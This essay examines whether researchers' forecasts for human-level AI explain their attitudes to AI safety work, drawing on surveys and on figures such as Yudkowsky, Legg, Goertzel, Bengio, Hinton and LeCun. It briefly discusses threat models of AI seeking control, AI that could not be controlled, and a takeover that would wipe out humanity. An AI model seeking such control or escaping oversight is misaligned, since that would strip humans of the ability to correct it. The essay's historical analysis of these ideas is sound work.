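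The language researchers' answers are also hard to explain. None of the six who responded expected AGI within 50 years, yet they showed more interest in alignment work than any other subfield. With so few responses, this could easily be chance.

### Reasons for declining, and what people did later

People who were not interested mostly said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, since they had other research priorities, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems first. Others felt they weren't at the forefront of the relevant research and wouldn't be a good fit. Almost all of the 13 who were potentially interested said they would need more knowledge of the problem, a more specific research question, or incentives to work on it.

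Neither list includes the remoteness of the problem among the main reasons. This reason may be underrepresented, because Gates didn't ask the people most likely to give it. Researchers who wanted examples from current systems could also have been politely saying that the problem is too remote. But most of the answers concern tractability and careers. Gates concluded that researchers probably thought they were being asked whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing work, and that they needed concrete technical problems more than general arguments.

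Many had also never considered alignment research. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and 30 of the 55 people who called the alignment argument valid had not heard of it. Some may have known the idea by another name, but the rest didn't know the field existed, so they can't have decided against working in it because they thought AGI was distant. Others assumed companies, governments or society were already handling the problem.

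In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and got 82 replies. Half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, seven of those 12 had said they weren't interested in alignment research, and the other five had given no clear answer. Of the 13 interviewees who had seemed interested, 11 replied, and none had done anything new at work. About three of the 11 would have if they had acted at the same rate as those who had said they weren't interested.

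The numbers are small, and Gates did not find out what most of the 12 had done. They may have done no more than mention the subject to a colleague. Still, interest in the interview was a poor guide to action, so the link between timelines and interest is weaker evidence about neglect. Timelines didn't clearly predict action either. People who expected AGI to take more than 200 years were less likely to report acting, but some of those who had said it would never happen did report it.

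### "Never" and "not for a long time"

Some of Kruel's respondents expected human-level AI, even fairly soon, but did not worry about it. In Gates's interviews, researchers who doubted it would ever come rarely worried. Together, the interviews suggest that willingness to work on safety depends first on whether a person believes AGI will come. The expected date may also matter, but mainly among those who believe it will.

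Even in conversations of up to an hour, it was hard to separate the belief that AGI would never happen from the belief that it was a long way off. The most common reason people gave for "never" was that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress, which is also a reason to think it is far away. Of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also gave a date, and two of those dates were within 50 years. Gates and Shermohammed checked four of the nine transcripts and found that each person gave the date after saying never. For these four at least, "never" was closer to a first impression than a settled belief, and a survey that recorded only their first answer would have counted them as disbelievers.

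## Early safety advocates and optimists with short timelines

If expected dates decided what people worked on, those who expected AGI soon would have worked on safety, and those who expected it late would not have. A few people wrote enough about both timelines and safety to test this. In the table, people "pursued" safety if they spent much of their own time on it or urged others to start work on it immediately.

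| | Pursued safety | Did not pursue safety |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | Eliezer Yudkowsky from about 2001; Shane Legg, while also building AGI | Yudkowsky in the late 1990s; Ray Kurzweil; Ben Goertzel |
| Long or uncertain timeline | Nick Bostrom; Stuart Russell | Robin Hanson; Michael Littman |

Hanson and Littman fit the view that long timelines made safety work seem less urgent, since both thought human-level AI was far off and gave that as one reason to wait. People with short timelines were split between safety advocates and optimists, and Yudkowsky appears in both groups.

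### Why Yudkowsky was in a hurry

Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. For the next few years he wanted this to happen as soon as possible, by any method that worked.

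He reconstructed his reasoning in a series of blog posts in 2008. As Yudkowsky's *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) describes it, his argument in 1997 began with the question of whether life has any meaning. Let p be the probability that it does, and D the good that building a superintelligence would do in that case. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, so building one makes no difference. The expected benefit is:

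p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = p × D

The possibility that life is meaningless doesn't affect the decision, however likely it is. People had argued about the meaning of life for so long that Yudkowsky thought only a superintelligence could discover it, which made D positive. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that was right or nothing was, and he saw no objection to building it in either case.

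He later found many errors in this reasoning, including the assumption that any mind intelligent enough to work out what is right would feel bound to do it. Someone who believes that has no reason to do safety work, no matter when they expect superintelligence to arrive.

Yudkowsky's forecasts about nanotechnology, rather than AI, made him want to build a benevolent superintelligence sooner. He feared that people would build weapons from molecule-sized machines first. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015, and gave at least a 70% chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction.

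His target dates came from the same fear. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed finishing a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He called this an "interventionist timeline", meaning that 2010 was a deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, not his guess at the most likely year. His mailing list announcement of January 1, 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, added the condition that work would start soon. In another early message, he said he would have a reasonable chance of succeeding by 2005 if given $100 million a year. His timeline was short in that he thought a small, well-funded group could build such an AI within a decade.

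### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky's change of view took two or three years and began with what he considered a minor flaw in his theory. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls noticing in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky did not want him to regret helping.

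He therefore started working out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI, in case a superintelligence found no purpose of its own. He says he did this because he was a perfectionist who wanted to repair the theory, and he didn't yet know that the problem was hard. He also says he could have excused himself by claiming that the world didn't have time. Other people who hoped to build AGI told him that safety was a poor use of resources when humanity might destroy itself before anyone finished an AI. A short timeline can therefore be an excuse for neglecting safety, just as people can use a long one to argue that it is too early to work on it.

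By 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky was describing Friendly AI, his name for AI with reliably benevolent goals, as a contingency plan. He had dropped his 1999 idea of a huge open-source project, but he still intended the Singularity Institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money. By his own account, he conceded a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and each time found a new justification for much the same plan.

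Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) traces the idea that finally changed his plans to a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen, without thinking or evolving. He had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and this gave him a third example of something that steers events towards a narrow range of results. He called this an optimization process. It needs a way to predict what its actions will lead to and a way to rank the results, but the ranking doesn't have to be good.

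Yudkowsky then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, to the extent the design made sense, the machine would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. Until then he hadn't been sure that a superintelligence could pursue something so pointless.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002 and says he decided to stop trying to build AI until he knew how to make it safe. He writes that stopping was hard partly because anyone who admitted to not being ready to write code immediately lost status among people working on AGI. He thinks this held him back more than any wish to reach the Singularity sooner. Concern about reputation could discourage safety work even among people who thought AGI was close.

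None of these steps involved a new estimate of when AI would arrive. In the comments on that post, Legg objected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky did not dispute the timing, but replied that people could not see what the problem required until they could turn their backs on their rivals and "the ticking clock".

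### Checking the story against the texts of the time

Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure of the order of these events, or even the year. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a page he edited with a LessWrong colleague, Ruby, puts the final break in 2003 rather than late 2002. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought that most of the change happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky remembered, and recalled feeling relieved when Yudkowsky's long document on Friendly AI appeared in late 2000 or early 2001. If the commenter is right about the document, Yudkowsky was doing serious safety work well before he gave up trying to build AI quickly.

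Accounts of Yudkowsky's aims before 2000 also conflict. He remembers making his plans between 1996 and 2000 without considering Friendly AI at all, but the Effective Altruism Forum post says that in 1999 he was already calling for people to rush to build friendly AI. Its author translates the term into modern language as "aligned AGI" and may be applying a later idea to an earlier text. Yudkowsky could equally have exaggerated his youthful ignorance in a series of posts about how wrong he had been.

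A message from January 2001 complicates the claim that Yudkowsky's timeline had nothing to do with his turn to safety. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that he had recently stopped imagining the Singularity as a "far-off celebration" for which all of humanity would pool its computers, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary machines. He was taking up Friendly AI around the same time. Perhaps safety began to seem more important once he pictured himself building the machine, though he doesn't mention this in his 2008 writing.

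More likely, the date mattered little. He was already aiming for 2010 in January 2000, before he remembers thinking about a fallback morality, and he wanted to start coding because he believed he could build the machine himself. He still felt hurried at the end of the process, writing on December 9, 2002, that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The early texts are imperfect evidence, though. The surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity* was last modified in April 2001, and a reader of *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version of the 1996 essay older than one updated in 2000.

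By 2010, the year Yudkowsky had once set as his target, his institute was much less sure that AI was close. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argued that people could not be very confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, because nobody knew how to build it. It still recommended allowing for earlier arrival, because the stakes were high and the date was uncertain. It even agreed with Hanson that reducing the risk would get easier as advanced AI came closer, and recommended starting with work whose benefits would compound. As the institute's commitment to safety grew, its expected date became vaguer and probably later, which is the opposite of what the distance reading predicts.

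### Legg's forecast and his choice of work

Legg's timeline hardly changed for years. In December 2009, he expected human-level AI between about 2025 and 2028 and was 90% sure it would come between 2018 and 2036 (Al Fin, 2009, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*). On December 31, 2011, he said he was once again leaving his forecast unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war.

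A log-normal curve rises to a peak and then falls away slowly, which puts the mean later than the mode. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, then:

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's mode was 13 years away and his mean 16. This implies a σ of about 0.37 and a median of about 2027, with a 10% chance by 2021 and a 90% chance by 2036. In Kruel's interviews, which Gyrodiot lists, Legg instead gave 2018 for 10%, 2028 for 50% and 2050 for 90%. His median was nearly the same in both cases, but his 90% date varied by 14 years depending on how he expressed his forecast.

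He has stayed close to that middle date since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a December 2025 interview in which he gave the 2028 date for an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. He expected AI that covers the full range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years later.

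Legg also took the danger seriously, telling Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money to be spent on the problem.

Yet in 2010 he had co-founded DeepMind, a company that set out to build AGI. His answers to Kruel help explain why. He said researchers could usefully address some theoretical questions, but most abstract analysis of safety would be "very shaky" because they could not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. He had made the same point to Yudkowsky in 2008, warning that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss something important. This is the second premise of the "too early"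 argument. Someone with Littman's timeline could use it to justify waiting, but Legg, who thought AGI was less than 20 years away, saw it as a reason to build.

Legg thought other people neglected the risks because they believed AGI was far off. He told Kruel that the main obstacle was cultural, and that serious study of the risks would "remain fringe" until people took the idea of human-level AGI in their lifetimes more seriously. He also worried that once they did, companies and governments might start to panic in secret and race each other. His explanation fits well with the years when hardly anyone discussed AGI, but less well with 2016 to 2022, when researchers' support for safety work rose while their forecasts did not change.

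### Goertzel and Kurzweil

Ben Goertzel ran two efforts to build AGI, a company and the open-source project OpenCog. In October 2010 he wrote an essay, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design proven to be safe will very probably end the human race. Commenters who hoped his project would fail had swamped his blog, and one had compared his work to the Holocaust.

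Goertzel could find no careful statement of the argument, so he wrote one himself, with four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself too quickly for people to stop it.
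4. Unless its design is provably friendly, such an AI would probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first reasonably plausible but doubted the others. He thought human values were robust because they had already changed many times, and he expected AI to improve gradually until it had clearly matched a very intelligent person. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Such a proof would rest on current physics, which might turn out to be wrong, and on a precise definition of "friendly", which nobody had.

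Goertzel still accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity, and he called its ethics "a Very Important Problem". He planned to build simple systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study how they behaved, and then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop AGI or other technologies from going wrong. He thought delay would also do harm, because AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. If his grandmother died of something AGI could have cured, he would hold it against the people who wanted to wait. Like Yudkowsky in the 1990s, he saw the prospect of AGI as a reason to hurry.

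The essay gives no arrival date, so his place in the table is partly an inference. He was trying to build AGI and expected to learn from early versions over the coming "years & decades". His disagreement with the Singularity Institute was less clear-cut than the essay's title suggests. The institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and given him the title of Director of Research. At the start of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate about AGI, the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, listed among their points of agreement that humanity was on a risky course.

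Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. Goertzel named him, along with Hanson and Bostrom, as someone who knew the institute's arguments well and rejected the Scary Idea, but he did so in one sentence and said little about Kurzweil's reasons. Kurzweil wrote about the dangers of AI, but he is much better known for welcoming it, and he did not make preventing a disaster his main work. His case shows that someone can publicly predict human-level AI soon and still be optimistic about it.

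### Bostrom and Russell

Bostrom was writing about the dangers of AI by the early 2000s, including in a 2002 overview of the ways humanity might end and a 2003 paper on the ethics of building a superintelligence. In the preface to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he said that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close or on its timing being predictable. He thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive this century.

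He had earlier been more willing to name a date, and in 1998 he set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. A short timeline may therefore have drawn him to the subject, even if he later stopped relying on it. Goertzel counted him among those who rejected the Scary Idea, though at least one LessWrong reader doubted this. If Goertzel was right, this case also shows that people could work on the risk without accepting the institute's strongest claim about it.

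Russell was already a leading AI researcher. In the 1995 first edition of their textbook, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded. His argument did not rely on ever-faster progress. He and Norvig observed that improvement in a technology usually speeds up and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, as doc.surf's *Technological singularity* notes. He expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, but used his comparison with an asteroid due in 2069 to argue that people should start preparing early.

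But neither Bostrom nor Russell was confident that AI would come late. "Somewhat likely" this century could easily include the next few decades, and "more than 25 years" could mean 30. Their cases show only that people could take up safety work without a short median timeline. The table includes no one who worked on safety while sure that AI was at least a century away, which is what it would take to show that the work requires no fear of early arrival at all.

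### What separated these people

Two other beliefs predict their choices better than their timelines do. The first is about what a superintelligence would do if nobody had designed its goals with care. Yudkowsky changed his work when he changed his mind about this. The second is about whether people can make useful progress on safety before they know how the AI will work. Legg and Goertzel both accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, but they doubted that theory alone would help much, and both kept trying to build it.

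These cases can refute only a strict version of the distance reading, in which everyone with a short timeline does safety work and nobody else does. A weaker version could still be true of the field as a whole. Suppose that 100 researchers had short timelines and 5% of them worked on safety, while 10,000 had long timelines and 0.5% did. Researchers with short timelines would then be ten times as likely to work on safety. Yet 95 of those 100 would be doing something else, and 50 of the 55 safety researchers would have long timelines, so it would be easy to find examples of every combination.

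The people in this group are also unusual. They published their forecasts, argued with each other online and became well known, mostly because they had strong opinions about AGI. A researcher who privately expected AGI in 2030 but kept working on speech recognition would not appear in it. Yudkowsky's case is the most informative because his earlier and later work can be compared, and his work changed far more than his timeline did. But he had no university post or grants to lose, so his case is a poor guide to how a machine learning professor would have reacted to the same idea.

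## Researchers who dismissed the risk, and those who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In the 2010s none of them made the dangers of advanced AI a priority. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, but LeCun did not. Unlike Yudkowsky, all three had spent decades in mainstream research, so their cases are better evidence about the field that neglected safety.

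### What researchers said at the time

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng in February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

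Ng's stated reason was that the risk was distant, which he based on his judgment of the methods of the time. He saw no realistic path from the software he was building to anything dangerous. Translation programs had processed nearly all the text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng talked about these missing ideas and gave no probability. His judgment about methods supports the first two premises of the "too early" argument.

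Ng may also have been estimating when AI would become sentient, rather than when it would reach human level. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that there was no clear path to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years. Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives requires neither sentience nor malice. Someone could agree with Ng about evil robots and still expect that, within 30 years, a machine will be capable of causing the problem Russell describes.

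Ng also thought the hype about evil AI was distracting people from the jobs that AI would eliminate. According to Fortune (2016), he told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that he was happy for others to set up a committee on killer robots, but added, "I don't want to be on it."

Two older researchers argued more directly from long timelines. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told The New Yorker in 2015 that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni had explored the philosophical questions in a short paper decades earlier and decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He said a lot of the disagreement came from people having different time scales in mind.

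Hinton also had a long timeline, but he didn't use it as an excuse. The New Yorker's reporter heard him talking with Nick Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070", and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

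When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he already accepted much of the case for concern in 2015. Perhaps his belief that AI was at least 55 years away made it easier to continue his research, but the reason he gave was curiosity.

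Other researchers judged the risk by the systems that existed at the time. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini describes representing Google at a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss its language model GPT-2. He went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no harm, but Carlini now thinks he was right "for the wrong reasons". The model was too incompetent to hurt anyone, so he could not infer from it whether its successors would be safe.

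### Krueger's account of his colleagues

David Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He had gone into AI largely because he feared it might cause human extinction. In 2026 he published a memoir, starting with The Real AI's *Diary of a Doomer*, about more than twelve years of arguing with other researchers over the risk.

Krueger's own career is an example of a shorter timeline leading to action. He had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Then, in late 2012, he watched Hinton's online course on neural networks, and it began to seem more like a couple of decades. He says he went in a single afternoon from not knowing what to study to knowing he had to join a group working on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. He already worried that AI would eventually replace people, so the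 shorter timeline seems to have led him to build a career around that worry. He had been considering seven subjects, from physics to sociology, and the course also showed him which field to join. Krueger (2023) likewise says in *Facing AI extinction* that before 2012 he didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime.

He expected to find that the experts in Montreal had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. Mostly they hadn't thought about it. When he told some of his labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

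The best evidence in the memoir is an email from the time. Bengio had sent the group's mailing list an article criticising the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015, along with a radio appearance in which he played down the risk. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the "alarmists" and that researchers should refocus radically on the safety problems, and pointed his colleagues to Kruel's interviews for more opinions. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. So Bengio knew the arguments, and had debated them at some length, about eight years before he acted on them.

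As Krueger remembers it, Bengio at first thought people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". He also argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. Neither objection depends on when advanced AI will arrive. Within a year or two, according to Krueger, Bengio called the concern valid and was glad that a few people were thinking about it, but he thought other problems were more pressing.

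Other researchers became more polite at about the same time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first safety workshop at a major machine learning conference had made the subject more respectable. Krueger would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision or some other topic. If he asked whether they were worried, they said "not really" and that they mostly thought about their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member. He says most people basically thought "Real AI was too far off", but the strangers in these conversations didn't give that or any other reason.

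Krueger had hoped that Stuart Russell's support would show the field that serious people were worried. Instead, people around Krueger dismissed Russell as a researcher in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning took over. Krueger also thinks that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun played down the risk partly because deep learning had long been an underdog and was finally succeeding, and they didn't want to spoil that success.

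That is a guess about other people's motives, although Hinton's remark about the sweetness of discovery gives it some support. Krueger also remembers all three dismissing the concern, which doesn't match how gloomy Hinton sounded in 2015. He also got at least one date wrong. In his first instalment, he implied that Russell began speaking out after Bostrom's book appeared in 2014. He corrected this in the second, because Russell had spoken on a conference panel in 2013. Krueger said in a comment that he tried to write his daily blog posts in one or two hours at most, which leaves little time for checking.

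He is also a campaigner who thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. After spending years losing the argument and then seeing his most famous opponents change their minds, he may well remember their objections as weaker than they were. The email is more reliable because he wrote it before he knew how things would turn out.

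### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio's account of his earlier view is close to the full "too early" argument. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. Because human-level AI seemed so distant, he and his colleagues imagined that it would be very different from the methods of the time, which made it hard to design safety measures for it.

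Ng seems to have concluded that human-level AI was distant because current methods weren't leading to it. Bengio recalls reasoning in the opposite direction, assuming that it would look unfamiliar because it was distant. If he remembers this correctly, his timeline shaped his view of whether safety work was tractable, and an earlier date could remove both reasons for waiting at once.

Bengio read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and followed its reasoning, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course and that the existential danger was far off. He thought it was good that some people studied safety and was content to continue his own research.

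He then describes changing his mind over several months. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had unexpectedly impressed him. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at deliberate reasoning, probably without any fundamentally new design. For over two years, Bengio had been working on a method that might supply the reasoning ability such systems still lacked. He began to see that he had to revise his estimates radically, and moved to a range of 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

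His concern grew over the same winter and spring. He signed an open letter calling for greater caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He later testified to the US Senate about the risks.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answers the objection that writing AI safety rules now is like writing airline safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. "I used to think exactly like this," he writes, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his forecast for advanced AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He adds that language models give good clues about what advanced AI will look like, which also weakens the objection.

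If both ranges were 90% intervals, with a 5% chance of an earlier date and a 5% chance of a later one, the chance of arrival within 20 years rose from 5% to 95%. By the measure used earlier, P(20) × c, where c is the chance that the work carries over, this makes the case for immediate safety work 19 times stronger even if c stayed the same.

Bengio also gives reasons that have little to do with when human-level AI will arrive. Bad actors could cheaply turn an innocuous language model into a harmful one. Digital minds have an advantage over people because computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than human speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. He also writes about his love for his grandchild, who was 20 months old. The child was born well before ChatGPT came out, so this love may explain how strongly Bengio reacted but is unlikely to explain why he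 changed his mind that winter.

He thinks psychology also affected his earlier view, and says he had been "somehow looking the other way". It is painful for researchers to believe that their life's work may be destructive, and he says people tend to brush the thought aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

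This gives some support to the pretext reading, since a long timeline is one of the reassuring arguments Bengio might have used. But that reading predicts that when his timeline shortened, he would find a new excuse and carry on as before, and he didn't.

### How Hinton changed his mind

Hinton attributes his change of mind mainly to a new view of how computers compare with brains. He had always believed that the brain was better than the systems he was building, and that making them more like brains would improve them. In February 2023 he had what TIME (2023) calls a "slow eureka moment", when he realised that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain but hadn't been scaled up as far.

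Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports the reasons Hinton gave that May. He said that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as one person, and that many copies of a model can run at once and share everything they learn. He also said that GPT-4 was starting to show common-sense reasoning, and he shared Russell's worry that a system able to set its own subgoals would seek more control. GPT-4 came out in March, so it can't have caused the realisation that Hinton dates to February, though it may have strengthened it.

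Hinton's new forecast was 5 to 20 years, but he has given his old one in slightly different forms. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him saying in May 2023 that he used to think such AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In August 2025, CNN gave the old estimate as simply 30 to 50 years, in an interview quoted by *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025).

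| Researcher | When he said it | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2015 | No sooner than 2070 | 2070 or later |
| Hinton | May 2023, recalling his old view | 30 to 50 years or longer | Depends when he held it |
| Hinton | May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Hinton | 2024 | 50% chance within 20 years | Even odds by 2044 |
| Hinton | August 2025 | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
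| Bengio | 2023, recalling his old view | 20 to 100 years, or decades to centuries | Depends when he held it |
| Bengio | 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |

Hinton's 2015 remark is the only old forecast here that was recorded at the time rather than remembered later. In it, he put AI at least 55 years away. He later remembered expecting it in 30 to 50 years "or even longer", which is consistent with the 2015 figure, but his view may also have shifted gradually before 2023. In that case, part of the change came before the chatbots, and the story of a sudden conversion is too simple.

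Hinton's 2024 forecast, from the Romanes Lecture at Oxford, is the most cautious of his recent ones, since it leaves a 50% chance that AI will take more than 20 years to become smarter than people. Analytics India Magazine, however, reports it as a further change prompted by faster progress. Hinton's sense of urgency has not depended on his forecasts getting steadily shorter.

Hinton's case supports the distance reading in a way that Bengio's doesn't, because Hinton's opinion on control hardly changed. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. In 2023 he made the same point to Lazarus, who was interviewing him for The Spectator, by asking for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. By then his estimate of when such AI would arrive had moved decades closer, and he had started to warn the public.

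However, his new belief about digital minds made AI look both nearer and more dangerous, so it could have produced the shorter timeline and the alarm separately, as the common-cause reading suggests. Leaving Google that spring, at 75 and partly because of his age, also made it easier for him to speak freely. He took up public warnings rather than a programme of safety research, and told the MIT Technology Review conference that he wished he had a simple solution to push, but he didn't.

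### How much weight these accounts can bear

Hinton and Bengio both revised their AI timelines and then, or at about the same time, their priorities. This is the strongest kind of personal evidence that the change in timelines caused the change in priorities. Bengio's case is especially useful because he had already encountered the arguments for concern in 2015 and again in 2019 without changing his work. The new factor in 2023 was evidence that the AI those arguments described might be close.

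But both men described their old beliefs only after abandoning them. Bengio's two accounts from 2023 differ slightly. One gives his old estimate as "decades to centuries" and the other as 20 to 100 years, and his confidence in his new range is 90% in one and 95% in the other. These differences are small, but people who have changed their minds often make their old views sound neater than they were. Bengio's account also isn't fully independent of Krueger's, since he thanks Krueger in his essay's acknowledgements. Press reports need care too. A BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that.

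Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind do not show how most researchers responded to shorter timelines. In the 2023 survey, support for more safety research had barely risen, although the pooled forecast for advanced AI had moved much earlier. If shorter timelines had affected most researchers as they affected Hinton and Bengio, support should have risen much more.

Bengio has not gone back to his old view. According to Futurism, he said in late 2025 that catastrophic harms were "three to 10 or 20 years" away. He was still warning of the danger in November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

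### LeCun and Jordan

LeCun drew the opposite conclusion from the same chatbots. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that large language models were not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence would need a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He had left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to found AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn how the world works from video. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* says he left because Meta had committed to language models in the belief that scale alone would produce human-level AI. So LeCun's view of the technology shaped his choice of job, although his company now also depends on that view being right.

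Yann LeCun dismissed the risk of human extinction from AI, as Forlini (2026) reported on October 1, 2026, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He gave his reasons in Seoul eleven days later, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He argued that because AI improves gradually in many areas, no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people.

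Of LeCun's arguments, only the remark about current AI concerns how far the technology still has to go. The others concern how people will design AI and how it will develop, and he could keep all of them even if he expected human-level AI in five years. His point about gradual progress is close to Hanson's, but Hanson used it to argue for waiting, while LeCun uses it to argue that a sudden takeover can't happen.

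He would be a strong counterexample to the distance reading if his timelines had shortened as much as Bengio's and he remained unconcerned, but it isn't clear that they have shortened that much. In a podcast interview about his new company, he suggested that machines might be as intelligent as a cat or a dog within five to ten years if things went well, and that human level might take 20 years or more if researchers met unforeseen obstacles. His forecasts are hard to compare with other people's because he rejects the term AGI, on the grounds that human intelligence is specialised rather than general. Twenty years was also the low end of Bengio's earlier range, which he held when he wasn't worried either.

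LeCun has made some concessions about what AI can do, but he has not become more concerned about its risks. In Seoul he said that current systems mostly reproduce knowledge that people have already built up, with two large exceptions, mathematics and software development.

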